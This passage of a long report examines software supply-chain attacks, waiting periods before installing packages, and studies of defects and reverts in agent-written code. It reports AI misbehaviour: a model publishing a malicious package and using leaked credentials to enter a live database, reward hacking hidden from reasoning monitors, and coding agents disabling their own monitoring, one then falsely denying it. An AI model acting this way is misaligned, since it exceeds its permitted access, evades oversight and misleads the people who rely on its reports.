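| Nx | August 2025 | About 2 hours | 4 hours 12 minutes | – |
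| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | – | About 2 hours | Over 2 billion in a normal week |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 before removal |
| Telnyx | March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | – |
| axios | March 2026 | About 6 minutes | About 3 hours | Over 100 million in a normal week |

The LiteLLM and Telnyx figures come from PyPI, and the ua-parser-js figures come from Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021). The Nx times come from the Nx project's published timeline, and the chalk and debug figures from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The axios removal time comes from Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, and the axios download figures from ReversingLabs. The six-minute figure is second-hand, from Heffner's *patch fast let it bake*, which reports that the security company Socket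 flagged the package.

In most of the defect studies above, detection took far longer than repair. In the axios attack, however, about 97% of the time passed after Socket's alert, so faster detection would have helped very little. For LiteLLM and Telnyx, the response took about as long as detection. A registry can shorten the response by acting automatically, as PyPI did when reports from trusted people triggered a quarantine of Telnyx.

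LiteLLM's malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, so removing them an hour sooner might have prevented about 47,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably smaller than the number of downloads, because one company's automated builds can download the same package many times.

Less popular packages can go unnoticed much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages. For 76% of them, a public security advisory appeared within a day of the version's release, but for 17% it took more than a week. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed a package, so removal was probably faster than these figures suggest.

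Scanning can find malicious packages that have few users, since it does not depend on a victim noticing the attack. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial in which an automated detector checked 91,949 PyPI packages. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with only two false alarms a day for people to check.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025 attackers released Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm and stole credentials from machines that installed an infected package. When it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to add itself to the victim's packages, whose users became the next targets. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025), Shai-Hulud and two other attacks in late summer and autumn compromised more than 500 packages. A second version of Shai-Hulud followed in November.

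There seems to be no published removal time or download count for the worm as a whole. Santos-Grueiro's sample includes five infected releases of two packages, one package from each wave. The registry removed all five releases within a day, but the two packages are a tiny share of those infected.

Removing each infected package within hours may not be enough to stop a worm. Let a be the number of new packages that an infected package infects per hour, and T the number of hours before someone stops it. On average, each infected package infects R = a × T others. If a is 0.5 and T is three hours, R is 1.5 and the worm keeps growing. If T falls to 1.5 hours, R is 0.75 and the worm dies out. T includes the time needed to cancel stolen tokens, because deleting an infected package does not stop an attacker who already has the token.

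### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the model had been instructed to break into a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. It chose a package name that it expected one of the fictional company's users to install.

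PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. One of these machines leaked its login details during the installation, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

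Anthropic took much longer to find a similar incident of its own. It discovered a January 2026 intrusion only in August, while assembling old test records for an outside evaluator. The company has since tested several monitors on these incidents. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as causing no real harm.

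### Why the xz backdoor lasted longer

The attack on xz, a widely used set of compression tools, was much harder to detect. Someone spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then used that trust to add a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran the software. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like ordinary test data. The first affected version appeared in February 2024.

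About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on his test system took roughly half a second longer than usual. He investigated and found the backdoor. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions, so the attack reached far fewer machines than it could have.

In the simple model of detection, the path ran on every remote login, but q was very low because the backdoor caused no obvious failure. The slowdown was a mistake by the attacker, and LiteLLM's attackers made a similar one. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, people discovered that malware because a bug in it kept starting copies of a process until a machine crashed. Without these mistakes, both detections might have taken much longer.

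### How many attacks would waiting have avoided?

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer or update tool ignore versions younger than a set age. The update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 to protect against deleted packages rather than malicious ones. Publishers could delete npm packages within 72 hours of release, which could break the builds of projects that had adopted them immediately.

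Waiting before adopting new package releases has spread quickly as a security measure. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists support in the main JavaScript and Python installers, but only a proposal for Go. By April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues examined had adopted Dependabot's version, and seven days was the most common setting. Dependabot now waits three days by default, except for security updates.

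Three lists of past attacks give an idea of the benefit. Besides Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases, there are ten attacks collected by the security engineer William Woodruff, whose results insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, quotes. daniakash, in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, lists 21 widely reported incidents with rough exposure times:

| Waiting period | Malicious releases avoided, of Santos-Grueiro's 41 | Attacks avoided, of Woodruff's 10 | Incidents avoided, of daniakash's 21 |
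|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | – | 7 |
| 3 days | 40 | – | 8 to 10 |
| 7 days | 40 | 8 | 11 |
| 14 days | 40 | 9 | 11 or more |

The one-day and three-day counts for the 21 incidents use daniakash's exposure times, except for Nx, which is counted as about four hours instead of a day. Five of the 21 did not involve a malicious package in a registry, so no waiting period in an installer could have stopped them. A seven-day wait would have avoided 11 of the other 16. The affected versions of xz were public for about five weeks, so a six-week wait would have avoided them. The list's exposure time for xz, more than two years, includes the attacker's preparation.

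The lists overlap, so they are not three independent confirmations. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first day, and waiting beyond three days adds none. The remaining release has no known removal time.

### Delayed fixes and early installers

Waiting also delays fixes. Accidental vulnerabilities on npm typically take about 71 months to become public, according to *Original Sin of npm* (2026), so three more days add little to their lifetime. But those days can be unusually dangerous because the fix is already public, as it was with Copy Fail.

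Dependabot and Renovate therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. This exception works only if someone has labelled the update as a security fix. As insanitybit points out, an attacker could also exploit it by publishing a malicious version and then reporting a vulnerability in the previous one to make people update immediately. Such a report would draw attention to the package, but a company that lets security updates skip the wait still has to check them by other means.

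Another objection is that waiting works only if someone else installs the package first. If everyone waits three days, the attack begins three days later. Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait benefit from the suffering of those who do not. As with accidental failures, having fewer early users delays the first useful report but does not change the average number of victims before it.

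This objection is strong when attacks are detected only through their victims, but scanners can detect them without ordinary users being harmed. Socket reportedly flagged axios within minutes, and the Mythos 5 package apparently reached only scanners before PyPI removed it. If such tools catch most malicious packages, waiting lowers the total number of victims. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks scanners would catch if no ordinary user installed a package early. For an attack like xz, which tools missed and a person noticed by chance, fewer early users could well delay detection.

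Attackers could also adapt by keeping malicious code inactive until the usual waiting period has passed. insanitybit is right that past attacks can't show how well waiting would work once most people do it. However, the inactive code would have to stay public for longer, and a scanner that reads code could find it before it runs.

A waiting period can also cover coding agents if it applies to every install on their machines. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine instead of project by project. An agent that can change this setting could still bypass the wait, so the protection is stronger if the company enforces it where the agent can't change it.

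Checking where a release came from can catch some attacks that a short wait misses. The installer pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a version if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one, such as no signed record of the automated process that built it. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this rule and a one-day wait would together have stopped all 41 malicious releases. On its own, the rule flagged 17, and attackers could have evaded it in 15 of those cases by adding evidence. It also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had backported by hand.

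## Does agent-written code fail or get reverted more than human code?

Agent-written code probably needs somewhat more bug fixes than human code, but the evidence is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. In the closest comparison, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Neither agent-written nor human-written lines consistently last longer, and revert rates vary by agent. Most of the data come from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

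### Four different outcomes

Studies of merged code often conflate modifications (any later edit or deletion of a line), reverts, defects and harm to users.

The due-date function at the invoicing company had a defect from the day of the merge, began causing harm on 31 March and was reverted on 17 April. If a colleague had edited the same line to allow for public holidays, that would have been a modification, but the defect could have remained. If the company had removed a working feature because customers disliked it, that would have been a revert without a defect. If no shop had complained, the repository would have shown no sign of trouble, even though customers were still getting wrong dates.

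Repositories record modifications and reverts directly. Researchers have to infer defects from later fixes, and repositories contain almost no information about harm.

### Fixes in the first month

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that repaired an earlier one. They used AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests that covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A later pull request was a candidate if it was meant to fix something, changed at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days. They labelled a sample of candidates by hand and had an AI model judge the rest. A second check by hand found that 54 of the 60 fixes the model had confirmed were genuine.

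This step removed most of the candidates. About 21% of agents' pull requests had a candidate fix, but only 74 of 2,012 (3.7%) had a confirmed one, compared with 95 of 4,063 (2.3%) for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The raw difference is about 13 more confirmed fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests.

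This doesn't necessarily mean that agents introduce more defects, because people may find agents' defects sooner. In the invented mixture of 100 defects used earlier, developers who fix each defect as soon as they notice it fix about 11 in the first 30 days. If the 55 defects with a common trigger surface twice as fast, the developers fix about 19, or 1.7 times as many, although the code has the same number of defects.

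Faster detection is plausible because agents often return to their own work. The same agent that wrote the original code made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests, while people made 89% of the fixes to human pull requests. Perhaps a developer tried the agent's result and asked for a correction, though some of the agents' fixes may have just finished the original task.

Agents' pull requests that later needed a fix looked much like the others when they were merged. Within a repository, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

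### Corrective work over a year

A month is too short to reveal most defects. Xia and Miller followed lines of code for up to 13 months and found that developers changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45).

Agent-written and human lines changed for different reasons. Agent-written lines were corrected at a 46% higher rate than human lines (interval 2% to 108%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed or removed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human lines. People made more than half of these fixes to agent-written lines.

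Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code, and 51% more of the most severe kind. The warnings came from a program that searches for known risky patterns, so some may be false alarms.

The higher rate of corrective work measures defects only indirectly. A fix can rewrite sound lines next to the faulty one, and a fix that replaces 500 lines affects the result more than one that replaces a single character. The result also depends on whether the researchers identified bug fixes correctly. They relied mainly on file types and keywords, and used an AI model for unclear cases. This method agreed closely with one researcher's labels on a sample of 100 commits.

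Xia and Miller also found that an increase of ten percentage points in the agent-written share of a project's code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit in the next month was corrective. Agents repairing old defects could explain part of this. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixes, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. But agents' repairs can't explain all of it, because the corrective share also rose among commits made by people.

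### Merging without review

Xia and Miller then calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and tested whether six project characteristics could explain the differences. Only one had a statistically significant association with the hazard ratio. Agent-written lines changed faster, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

In their model, the ratio is 1.75 times as high for a project that reviews nothing as for one that reviews everything. Each additional ten percentage points without review therefore multiplies the ratio by 1.75^0.1, or about 1.06. If a project went from 20% to 70% unreviewed, its ratio would be about 32% higher.

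This finding matters because many changes made by agents get little human attention. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. But the finding is weak evidence that skipping review causes defects. Xia and Miller's "maintenance burden" includes every kind of change to a line, so a new feature counts as much as a bug fix. The confidence interval for the factor of 1.75 runs from 1.01 to 3.04, and all six characteristics together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. A young project might skip reviews and also rewrite its code every few weeks, without either practice causing the other.

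Xia and Miller suggest that projects with weaker safeguards generally have a heavier burden, but their estimate for testing does not support this. It points to a heavier burden in projects where tests make up more of the changed files, though it was not statistically significant.

A company could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which of its agents' low-risk changes a person reviews, then comparing how many confirmed fixes the reviewed and unreviewed changes need over the following year.

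### How 88 analyses of the same code can disagree

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found results more favourable to agents. They tested whether agent-written code is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. They followed 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. Developers changed agent-written lines more slowly than human lines in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 when every pull request had equal weight. When every line had equal weight, the ratio was 0.91 and not statistically significant.

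The researchers explain the difference with a made-up repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. As a result, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes a typical contribution.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed the same code in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026). They varied how they tracked a line as the code around it moved, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared agents with people across all repositories or only within the same one. Half of the analyses covered Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, and the rest covered the four agents that developers supervise more closely.

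| Agents and method | Changed later than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner than human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, allowing for related lines | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin, allowing for related lines | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Supervised agents, treating lines as independent | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Devin, treating lines as independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |

The last two rows are misleading because lines often change together. In one repository, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin to pass an automatic check. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code does not last.

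Rahman and colleagues therefore based their main estimates of uncertainty on whole repositories. In one analysis of Devin, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.90, this widened the confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. The wider interval is compatible with developers changing Devin's lines at anywhere from less than half to almost twice the rate for human-written lines, so it does not establish that Devin's lines last longer, as the narrower interval seemed to.

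A single pull request contained 41.7% of the lines Devin had written, and developers changed few of them. Excluding that pull request raised the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, though neither figure was statistically significant. The method of tracking lines also mattered. Some programs identify a line by its number, so they can record it as changed when someone inserts another line above it. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 36% of the changes this method recorded were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracks the line itself.

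To see how many of the verdicts could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "agent" and "human" 500 times. The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would produce, mostly because of Copilot. Devin had few results in the first or last column of the table, no more than chance could explain. This does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 repositories contained both. With so few, a comparison within repositories could detect a difference only if developers changed Devin's code at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

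### What happened to the corrective-work result?

Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective work to their own data. Agent-written code needed less corrective work than human code when they identified bug fixes mainly by keywords (hazard ratio 0.68), but more when AI models classified the commits (1.37). Neither result was statistically significant.

The second figure deserves more weight because the AI models agreed with human labels far better than the keywords did. It is also fairly close to the 1.49 that Xia and Miller found with the same type of model. The new analysis therefore does not refute their finding, but it shows that the finding could depend on how the researchers classified commits. Xia and Miller could test this by having several AI models reclassify the commits in their own, more recent data.

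After correcting for the AI models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed earlier code fixed a defect, whether agents or humans had written that code. The number of fixes could still differ. If developers changed one group's code twice as often, that code would get twice as many fixes at the same share.

The researchers also found that people made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agent-written code. That figure covers every kind of change over at least five months, while the finding that agents make most of the fixes to their own pull requests covers only confirmed fixes within 30 days, so both can be true.

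### Code that disappears within days

Two other findings seem to support the idea that agent-written code is disposable. Popescu and colleagues compared commits by five agents with human commits over periods of three days to three weeks. Rahman and colleagues report that human commits kept all their added lines more often than any agent's did, though the differences were small.

When Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison on their own data, some agents' code lasted longer than human code and some didn't. After three weeks, 92% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 96% for Copilot, 93% for Codex, 89% for Devin, 82% for Claude Code and 77% for Cursor. When they compared agents and people only within the same repositories, Copilot was the only agent whose code clearly differed from human code, and it lasted longer. Much of the original ranking may therefore reflect the projects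 in which people used each agent.

The second finding comes from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), which examined new functions and classes, the named building blocks of a program. Among those that developers later removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agent-written code and 34 days for human-written code. Developers removed only about 540 of the 7,338 written by agents (7.3%) and 330 of the 8,089 written by people (4.1%), so 3 days is not the typical lifetime of an agent's function.

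Agents had more of their functions and classes removed, but not necessarily because of defects. Pham and Ghaleb point out that agents did more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. In one example, an agent's documentation pull request added a function that another pull request removed two days later. The counts may also be inaccurate because they identified functions and classes by searching for text patterns, which can miss some or mistake a comment for code.

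### Do people revert agents' changes more often?

Published revert rates range from less than 1% to more than 14%, mainly because researchers count different things. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests contained at least one commit that reverted something. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot.

This figure probably doesn't measure how often merged code is reverted. Commits inside a pull request normally come before its merge, so most of these reverts were probably made while the pull request was still open. The sample also probably includes many unmerged pull requests, since it is almost as large as the full set of 33,596 agent pull requests in that part of AIDev, about 9,600 of which were unmerged. Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted changes as unsuitable after integration, but finding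 a revert in a pull request does not show that it happened after the merge.

The way people use each agent could explain some of the gap between Codex and Copilot. Developers usually review Codex's work before they open a pull request, so the pull request doesn't show any earlier corrections. Copilot often makes its corrections in an open pull request, where researchers can see them.

A revert does not necessarily mean the code had a defect. In a sample of 500 reverting commits, incorrect behaviour accounted for only 22% of the causes. Another 22% were unintended side effects or overcomplicated solutions, and 18% were code quality problems.

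Two other studies compare agents with people:

| Agent | Agent's revert rate | Human revert rate | Unit and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% | Pull requests, Kraishan |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% | Pull requests, Kraishan |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% | Pull requests, Kraishan |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% | Pull requests, Kraishan |
| Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% | Pull requests, Kraishan |
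| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | Commits, Khosravani and Mockus |
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | Commits, Khosravani and Mockus |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | Commits, Khosravani and Mockus |

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain. All the rates are probably too high, because Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if any revert touched the file it had changed most, even if that revert undid someone else's work. If ten pull requests change the same file and one is reverted, this method can count all ten as reverted. This makes agents that work in frequently changed files look worse. The agents' pull requests also came from many repositories that were not in the human sample, so Codex's lower revert rate may partly reflect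 the projects that use it.

Khosravani and Mockus counted individual commits, which gives much lower rates. They also found that when a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all commits would suggest. They see this as evidence against the idea that agents introduce more defects.

However, their measure counts only bug fixes by people. If agents repair most of their own faults, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for the first month, it misses many defects in agent-written code. The figure could also be low because agents work in files where people rarely fix bugs.

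None of these counts includes faults that nobody notices. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes by agents that were meant to make a program faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the program slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they did not check whether the change had worked. A developer has little reason to revert a change that fails to speed up the program, because the program still runs and its tests pass.

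### How much "human" code did agents write?

All these comparisons depend on knowing who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents and found that an agent had made substantial changes in 88.9% of them. People had made all the substantial changes in 6.2%.

Labeling errors in the human group are harder to find. In a later check of 200 supposedly human pull requests, Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% showed signs of undisclosed AI use and that simple automation programs had made another 21%. Such a check would not catch code that someone copied from a chatbot without saying so. Searching for a single sign of AI use can miss almost all of it. Of the 850,157 commits made with Claude Code that Khosravani and Mockus found, only 3.3% came from its official account.

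Undisclosed AI use tends to shrink the measured difference between agent-written and human code. Suppose agent-written code needs 1.5 times as many fixes as human code, but agents wrote 20% of the code labelled human. The code labelled human then needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as many fixes as truly human code, so researchers would measure a ratio of about 1.36 instead of 1.5.

A patch in Linux 6.15 shows how such mislabelling happens. It was credited to Sasha Levin, the stable kernel maintainer who built AUTOSEL, but he revealed in a 2025 talk that a language model had written all of it, including the description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who accepted it, did not know that a model had written it. He later said that if he had known, he would have looked more closely and found a very minor mistake.

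One small mistake doesn't show how reliable such patches are in general, since people make small mistakes too. But the case strengthened the argument for disclosure, because it showed that a maintainer might review a patch differently if he knew how it was written. Under the kernel's rules, contributors should now use an "Assisted-by:" tag to name the AI tools they used, and the person who submits the patch remains responsible for it. The tag could also help researchers compare defects in AI-assisted and other kernel patches, if contributors use it consistently.

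### The comparison that is still missing

No study has measured detection latency for agent-written and human defects of equal severity. The closest evidence is Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data on when defects were fixed. For both agent-written and human code, about half of the fixes made in the first 30 days came within the first week. But these dates record repair rather than detection, and they exclude every defect that took longer than a month to fix. The study also counts a misspelt label the same as a fault that deletes customers' data.

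A difference is plausible in either direction. Developers often return to an agent's work within days, which gives them an early chance to notice mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that when Devin changed its own code, it did so a median of 2.8 days after the merge. But if nobody on a team has read the code closely, people may take longer to recognise a strange result as a defect.

A fair study would compare agent and human changes merged in the same month, in similar parts of the same projects. Researchers would record when someone first reported each defect, how serious it was and how often the faulty code ran. Two or three years later, they would search all the code for missed defects, using the best tools available and without knowing who had written it.

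The second search could reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the first year, people find 30 serious defects in agent-written code and 20 in the same amount of human code, so the agent-written code appears 50% worse. If the second search finds another 10 in the agent-written code and 40 in the human code, the human code had more defects in total, 60 to 40, and people had just noticed the agents' defects sooner.

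## When do good figures on these measures hide danger?

Low defect counts, few reverts and fast recovery can mean that software is safe, or that nobody has looked hard for faults. The figures can also mislead if people or agents benefit from improving them, if an average hides a few disasters, or if an agent can interfere with the monitoring. Teams can check their figures by planting known faults or comparing the results of independent searches, but they need the consent of the people whose work they test.

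### Looking less hard

Suppose two teams each have the 100 invented defects used earlier. The average detection latency is 0.4 years for 55 of them and four years for the other 45. One team tests its old code, investigates odd complaints and eventually finds all 100. The other reacts only to obvious failures and never finds the 45 with rare triggers.

| | Thorough team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
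| Defects recorded | 100 | 55 |
| Mean detection latency | 2.0 years | 0.4 years |
| Defects never found | 0 | 45 |

The careless team looks better on both figures it can calculate. It will probably have fewer reverts too, because it knows of fewer faults. A project that starts to search harder looks worse because it finds more faults. The number of vulnerabilities that kernel developers learned of per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI tools came into use, but that does not mean the code became four times worse.

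Outages usually reveal themselves, because customers report them within minutes. Leaked data, slightly wrong invoices and backdoors are much less likely to do so, and an engineer noticed the backdoor in xz by chance. A project can keep its search effort constant and watch the trend, but its programmers and agents may gradually learn to avoid only the faults that these searches find.

### Improving the figure instead of the code

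A team can lower its revert rate without writing better code. It can fix forward even when a revert would be safer, or describe an outage as maintenance. It can also choose the point from which it measures detection time. Detection took about ten minutes from the official start of the Microsoft 365 outage, but the defect had been running for more than three months.

A team can also lower its failure rate by splitting its changes into smaller ones. If ten of its 100 changes are faulty, the rate is 10%. If the team splits every change into five parts and each fault ends up in one part, ten of 500 changes are faulty and the rate falls to 2%, but users still get the same ten defects.

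Some of this behaviour is good practice, since small changes are easier to test and revert. A company can therefore let its engineers choose how to package and repair changes, but use a measure that does not depend on their choice, such as the hours per month customers spend with a faulty version. Someone outside the team should decide what counts as faulty.

Agents could learn similar tricks if a company trained them, or chose between them, based on their revert rates. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for success and loses 2 for a detected violation, and it succeeds in 60% of tasks if it obeys the rule and 90% if it breaks it. Obeying earns 0.6 points on average, while breaking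 the rule earns 0.9 − 2d, where d is the chance of detection. The agent therefore scores higher on average by breaking the rule whenever d is below 15%.

A penalty of 10 points would lower that threshold to 3%, but the violations that still benefited the agent would be the ones the monitor almost never caught. Baum argues that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor does not remove the incentive. This argument about incentives is not evidence of how often real agents behave this way.

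Google has published a measured example from a related setting. In one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

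- Words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

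In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But revert counts could be similarly misleading if agents learned to avoid having their changes reverted rather than to avoid introducing defects. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A software company could keep at least one measure that it never uses to reward or train anyone.

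Newer models may also be less inclined to cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That drop is reassuring if the test can detect cheating that a model conceals.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

Two invented projects each fix 100 defects in a year:

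| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Defect lifetimes | 50 of 10 days, 50 of 30 days | 96 of 5 days, 4 of 380 days |
| Mean | 20 days | 20 days |
| Median | 20 days | 5 days |
| 95th percentile | 30 days | 5 days |
| 99th percentile | 30 days | 380 days |

Project B looks as good as Project A on the mean and better on the median. Even its 95th percentile, the lifetime that 95% of its defects do not exceed, looks normal.

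If harm grows steadily with time and all the defects are equally serious, the mean correctly shows that the projects are equally dangerous, because defects spend a total of 2,000 days in the code in each. But harm often jumps when a delay passes some limit. If both projects keep backups for 60 days, for example, only Project B can run out of clean copies before it discovers that a defect has been corrupting data.

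Average recovery time can also hide differences in severity. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million machines and was withdrawn after 78 minutes. If a company had withdrawn 99 updates with minor faults after 20 minutes each, adding a failure like CrowdStrike's would raise its average only to 20.6 minutes.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair on 3 October. It had taken an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. That agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitoring to match a reference version,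 then falsely told the user it had not done so.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents may have been too determined to finish their tasks. It said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring. It did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

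Whatever the agent's motive, a security team that receives no alerts records no incidents. Ordinary programming can produce a milder version of this problem. Suppose the invoicing company asks an agent to reduce the errors in its log. The agent makes the program leave the due date blank whenever the calculation fails, instead of recording an error. The error count falls to zero, but shops send out invoices with no due date.

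OpenAI found both cases, so the agents had not disabled everything that could expose them. But no automatic safeguard stopped either run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). The disclosure also could not include any case OpenAI had missed.

### Planting known faults

A team can estimate how many faults it misses by fault seeding, or planting known faults and recording how many of them its people and tools find, and how soon. Someone outside the team chooses the faults and keeps the list where neither the team nor its agents can read it. The faults should go into a test copy or another place where they can't hurt customers. The invoicing company, for example, could set up a fictitious shop and put wrong due dates on that shop's invoices.

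Suppose an auditor plants 50 faults and the team finds 30 of them (60%) within 90 days, along with 24 real defects. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the team also found about 60% of the real defects, so there were about 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total and 16 remain. With only 50 planted faults, chance alone makes the 60% uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the total could be from about 33 to 52.

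A greater danger is that the planted faults are too easy to find. If the team finds 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the 24 real faults it found come from a total of 80, so 56 remain, not the 16 estimated from the 60% rate. Auditors can reduce this error by planting copies of old defects, including some that went unnoticed for years. Gushchin's test of Sashiko, an AI reviewer, on 1,000 known kernel bugs was similar, though it measured only what Sashiko could find by reading patches. But AI tools may recognise well-known old defects from their training data, so auditors should add new ones.

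### The flawed patches from the University of Minnesota

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux reviewers in this way without asking them. In August 2020 they used false identities to send kernel developers deliberately faulty patches, according to a timeline posted to the kernel mailing list. They wanted to show that someone could slip vulnerabilities into the kernel. They sent three such patches, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately faulty code reached the mainline.

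The worst disruption came eight months later. In April 2021 another developer at the university posted a faulty patch based on the output of an experimental analysis tool, and Kroah-Hartman took it for more sabotage. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes how he prepared to revert 190 of the university's earlier changes and set aside another 68 for manual review. His suspicion was wrong, and kernel developers dropped most of the reverts, according to *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* (destinyland).

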